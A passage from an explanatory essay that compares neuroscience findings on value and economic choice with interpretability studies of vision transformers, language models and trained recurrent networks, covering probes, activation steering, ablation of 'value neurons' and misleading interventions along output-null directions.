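In the middle layers, copying the square's token from the run with two objects into the run with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. Copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. This was the most surprising result, because the square was in both images. If its token had described only the square, swapping it should have made no difference.

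These tokens probably carry partial information about the count. When the researchers removed two objects from an image of three, swapping the remaining object's token changed the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The probes also used only one token at a time, while the network can combine many. Weak signals in individual tokens may therefore add up to a strong one, just as 10,000 neurons that each barely predict a choice can together determine it.

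In the final layers, by contrast, researchers could decode the count from an object's token, but the token no longer affected the answer. This is partly because a standard vision transformer takes its answer only from the token for the whole image, so the object tokens cannot affect the output after the last layer. Decoding accuracy does not show whether a token affects the output.

The negative result for the whole-image token in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Later layers keep adding information to this token from the object tokens, which still describe the original image, and this could overwrite the swapped count. As with redundant brain regions, changing one copy of a signal may have no effect even if the network normally uses it. Swapping the object tokens at the same time would test this explanation.

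### A preference direction in a language model

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran an experiment more like the ones with juice. They had two language models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to do, such as solving a maths problem or writing a piece of fiction. From many such choices, they estimated a utility for each task for each model, a number that is higher the more often the model picks that task over others.

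The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the marker that ends the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to adjust it and another 1,000 to test it.

| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual utility, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Same, for topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
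| Effect of steering on choices | Very large | None comparable |

A probe could predict utility fairly well just by recognising the content of a task. If a model usually prefers fiction to maths, a probe that only detects maths will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a similar probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. The probes trained on the models' own activations predicted utility better, and their advantage was larger on new topics. This is a strict test, because the encoder may also contain some information about how good or bad things are.

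Better evidence comes from changing the preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Adding an instruction such as "you adore cheese" made the models more likely to choose tasks about cheese and raised the probe's ratings. For tasks on the instruction's topic, the change in rating correlated with the change in choices at about 0.95. Letting a monkey drink one juice before it chooses tests a value signal in the same way.

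In another test, the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe normally gave harmful tasks much lower scores than harmless ones, but with this instruction it gave them higher scores. The probe on the text encoder still gave harmful tasks lower scores, so the character description alone does not easily explain the reversal.

### Steering the choice

To find out whether Gemma uses this direction, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other task's words:

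x → x + cw for one task, and x → x − cw for the other.

The largest changes were 6% of the average length of the activation vector. Gemma's rate of choosing the first of these tasks ranged from about 1% at one extreme to about 99% at the other. The researchers tested 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect, so a general disturbance cannot explain the result. Changing only one task's activations also shifted Gemma's choices, but by less.

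The effect is large and has the predicted sign, which makes it much stronger evidence than a probe alone. But the direction may also carry something other than value. A tendency to do a particular task would produce the same choices, as in the dispute over value and policy in the brain. The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. This suggests that the direction reflects something broader than preference, such as a general distinction between good and bad.

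Steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26 and best in layer 23, whereas the probe generalised best in layer 32. If the researchers had steered only in the layer with the best decoding, they would have found little effect. One possible reason is that the model has already used the information from the words describing the tasks before the later layers. The signal would then remain readable after the model had used it, like the count in the final layers of the vision transformer.

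The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, but steering Qwen did not produce a comparable change in its choices. Qwen may not use the direction, or it may use it in a way that steering one layer can't affect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Qwen's architecture, in which only some parts of the network process each word. They also found several directions at right angles to one another that predicted preferences about equally well on familiar kinds of task, and they do not claim that their direction is the only one.

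### Why the best decoder may steer badly

A direction that decodes an outcome very well can still steer the model poorly, even within one layer. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that received conflicting instructions from its developer and its user. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of the counted responses. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%, while steering along the average of four other probes' directions raised it to 53.0%.

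The earlier two-cell example shows how this can happen. One cell carries value plus noise, and the other carries only the same noise. The best decoder has weights of 1 and −1, but a change in value affects only the first cell, so its natural effect on the pair is (1, 0).

Suppose a later unit adds the two rates. When value rises by 1, so does the unit's input. If an experimenter steers along the decoder's direction, adding 1 to the first cell and subtracting 1 from the second, the input doesn't change. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the unit doesn't respond to value, because the steering produced a pattern that value never produces. Steering along (1, 0) would have raised the input. The best-separating direction in the study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues also corrects for noise shared between units, so something similar may have happened there.

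### "Value neurons" and mathematical reasoning

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses "value" in a different sense, to mean the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from a partly written solution. This is an expected reward, like the expected water in the two-step task, and it need not reflect what the model would choose.

They trained a small network to predict this value from a language model's activations, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The prediction hardly got worse with fewer than 1% of the inputs left. They call the remaining units value neurons. Before a model began its answer, these neurons predicted whether it would succeed with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing, so the signal was useful but far from precise.

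Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 75.2% of a set of maths problems correctly. They repeated this in four layers, and compared it with setting the same share of other units to zero. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards:

| Units set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
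| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random units | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Units that best predict the next word | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Units with the largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Units chosen by Wanda | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

Wanda is a method for finding the connections that matter most to a network, using their weights and the activity passing through them. The controls show that the model can usually lose 1% of the units in a layer without much harm, including when those units were selected by a probe for something else.

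The damage was also selective. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero reduced accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed much less, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

This pattern is consistent with a special role in reasoning, but general damage could also produce it. If the damage made each step of an answer go wrong 5% of the time, a one-step answer would be correct 95% of the time, but a 20-step solution would be correct only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. The damage would therefore reduce accuracy far more on long chains of reasoning than on short factual answers, even if the damaged units had nothing to do with expected success.

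Xu and colleagues also caution that their value neurons may overlap with units that have unusually large activations. Setting such a unit to zero makes a much bigger change than setting an ordinary one to zero, and could disrupt everything later layers do. This concern is more serious because the choices made by Wanda, which takes activity into account, did considerable damage in layer 3. A stricter control would match each value neuron with another unit whose activations are just as large but don't predict success. The researchers also note that probes trained on different sets of answers may select different neurons, and describe the evidence as preliminary.

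It is also unclear why a model would need this signal to choose its next word. As motivation, Xu and colleagues use an equation for an ideal learner:

log π(a | s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ.

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing the word a after the text s, Q(s, a) is the expected reward after adding that word, V(s) is the value of the text so far, and τ controls how random the choices are. Comparing two possible words, a and b, gives

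log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / τ.

The value V(s) cancels out because it is the same for every word. The equation gives good reason to expect a capable model to contain information about value, but the model could make all its choices without using V as a separate signal. To show that the model uses the signal, researchers could raise or lower the activity of value neurons within its normal range and test for a specific change, such as whether the model abandons an approach when its predicted chance of success falls. A loss of accuracy alone would not show this, because it could have many other causes.

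### When an intervention creates its own effect

A successful intervention can be misleading too, because it may push activity through a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units' activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃,

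where h₂ and h₃ are the activations of the second and third units. The output is always equal to x. The first unit carries the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always stays at zero, so only the third does any work.

Suppose that the network runs on an input of 1, and that researchers swap in activations from a run on an input of 5:

| What they swap | Activations afterwards | Output |
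|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap changes activity only along a direction that weights the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the swap spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The second unit becomes active for the first time, and the output changes to 5. A researcher who tried only this swap would conclude that the direction carries the input to the output. Swapping both units completely has no effect, which shows that this conclusion is wrong.

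Partial silencing created an artificial effect of value in much the same way in the earlier example with two neurons.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. The researchers searched one layer for a direction that would shift the model's preference towards the wrong name. Swapping activity along this direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer increased that preference by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer are output-null, and when the researchers removed the output-null part of their direction, its effect fell to 13.5%.

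Swapping the whole state at the same place and removing the output-null part are useful checks, but they don't settle every case. At another point in the same model, the researchers found a direction that kept most of its effect when they removed the part without a direct route to the output, and they had other evidence that the model used it. Yet *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that swapping that direction alone had a larger effect than swapping the whole state. Researchers also disagree about how much the problem matters, and Wu and colleagues have argued that the effects of unusual routes can still be meaningful.

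### Activity outside the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often produce activations that the network would never produce by itself. Suppose that two units' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, and that they are (1, 0) in one run and (0, 1) in another. If researchers combine the first unit's activation from the first run with the second unit's from the second, they get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found activations outside the natural range with three widely used methods, and mention experiments that multiplied a feature's activation by up to 15.

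A departure doesn't matter if the new activity lies along output-null directions, because it then has no effect on the rest of the network. It is harmful when it opens a dormant route, as in the network with three units, or when it changes behaviour in situations that the researchers didn't test. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants to control a model may not care which route the steering takes, but anyone who wants to know how the model normally chooses has to know the route.

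Keeping changes to the activations small reduces the risk of a misleading result but doesn't eliminate it. In the network with three units, the misleading swap moves the activations by 2.8, only half the natural distance of 5.7 between the two runs. The result is still unnatural because the second unit is never active otherwise. The changes that steered Gemma were also small compared with its overall activity, but they could in principle still have worked through a dormant route. Gilg and colleagues did find, by swapping natural activations, that the marker where their probe decoded the utilities is important for the model's choices, which makes an entirely artificial effect less likely.

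Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing unnatural activations when they searched for directions. Telling harmless interventions from misleading ones is harder. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so it is difficult to test a method for detecting misleading ones.

### Strong signals and weak ones

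Even a sound intervention can only test the signals researchers thought to look for, and they tend to look for strong ones. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, one easy and one hard. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, and its last step was the same for each. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variation in activity, and the hard feature only about 5%.

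Someone who judged importance by the size of a signal would therefore think that the network mainly calculates the easy feature. More units responded to it, and even most units that carried the hard feature responded more strongly to the easy one. Part of the difference arose because the network learned the easy feature first, and training it on the hard feature beforehand made the difference smaller. There are also more ways to represent a hard feature, which can spread its signal over many directions.

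We do not know whether brains have the same bias. If they do, researchers could focus on strong, simple signals such as expected reward and overlook weaker ones that matter just as much for choice. In the two-step task, for example, the reward signal in the rats' OFC was stronger than the signal whose loss explained the effect of silencing.

Interventions don't fully solve this problem. Researchers usually choose what to change by first decoding it, so they may never test a signal that their decoders miss. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one signal can overwhelm the contributions of others, making that signal look like the only cause of a behaviour.

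In the extreme case, a system can use information that no simple decoder could find. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step depends on the hidden numbers, but a linear decoder would not find them. Lampinen and colleagues note that this is too slow for many practical uses, so brains are unlikely to do anything like it. But it proves that a brain region could, in principle, use value even if we can't decode value from its activity.

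### Networks trained on economic choice

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 networks of 256 units each on the same kind of choices that monkeys make. As in the cortex, 80% of the units excited others and 20% inhibited them, and the units within a network sent signals back and forth. The networks learned five tasks from rewards alone, including choices between two goods in different amounts, choices with uncertain rewards and choices between offers shown one after the other. They chose the better offer more than 90% of the time.

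Training did not specify which types of cell the networks should develop, but all 20 developed units that tracked offer value, chosen value or the choice itself. These signals peaked in that order during a trial. Most of the units that responded to the task mixed several variables, while the most strongly tuned ones tended to carry just one. If the same is true of the OFC, different criteria for selecting cells could explain part of the disagreement about whether its cells fall into categories.

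The researchers then damaged the networks in several ways:

| Damage | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing all connections among the 256 units | Information about value remained, but the network could not choose |
| Silencing units that fire less as value rises | Much less accurate choices in every task |
| Silencing inhibitory units that carry the choice | Accuracy fell at least as much as after silencing excitatory units that carry the choice |
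| Silencing excitatory units that carry the chosen value | The same |
| Silencing a group of units active mainly for successive offers | Mainly impaired choices between successive offers |

The first result clearly shows that value can be decodable from a network without being enough for a choice. In these networks, the connections that bring in information about the offers already combine amount, probability and preference into something close to value. Comparing the values requires the connections among units, through which units that favour one option excite inhibitory units that suppress the other. An experimenter could still decode value from a network that lacked the connections among units.

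It is less certain what the damaged networks had lost. The researchers measured the damage by how often networks completed trials, which required waiting for a signal before responding. A network might fail because it can't compare the offers, or because it can't wait and respond at the right time. Experiments that silence the OFC face a similar difficulty when the animal has to pick a side as well as compare values.

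Each network also had two outputs, one that selected an action and one that predicted the reward. The prediction guided learning but did not influence the network's choices after training. Some of the chosen value signal may therefore have developed to support learning. But silencing the excitatory units that carried this signal made choices less accurate, so these units seem to have contributed to choosing too. However, silencing them could also have reduced accuracy by upsetting the balance between excitation and inhibition.

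These networks resemble the OFC more than language models do, but they are still very simple. They receive amounts and probabilities as ready-made numbers, have no thirst or sense of taste, and consist of one group of units instead of many connected regions. Battista and colleagues present them as a general framework for economic choice, not as a model of OFC anatomy.

Similar cells have also appeared in networks with different designs. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (2017), one network made the decisions and a separate one predicted the reward to guide learning. The second network developed diverse responses that resembled those in the monkey OFC. A third design, in *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* (2018), was built to explain how the OFC learns to represent the structure of a task,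 but it can also account for the mixture of value signals. Because the same types of cell can develop in a network that chooses, one that only helps another network learn, and one that represents task states, finding them in a monkey does not show which of these functions they serve.
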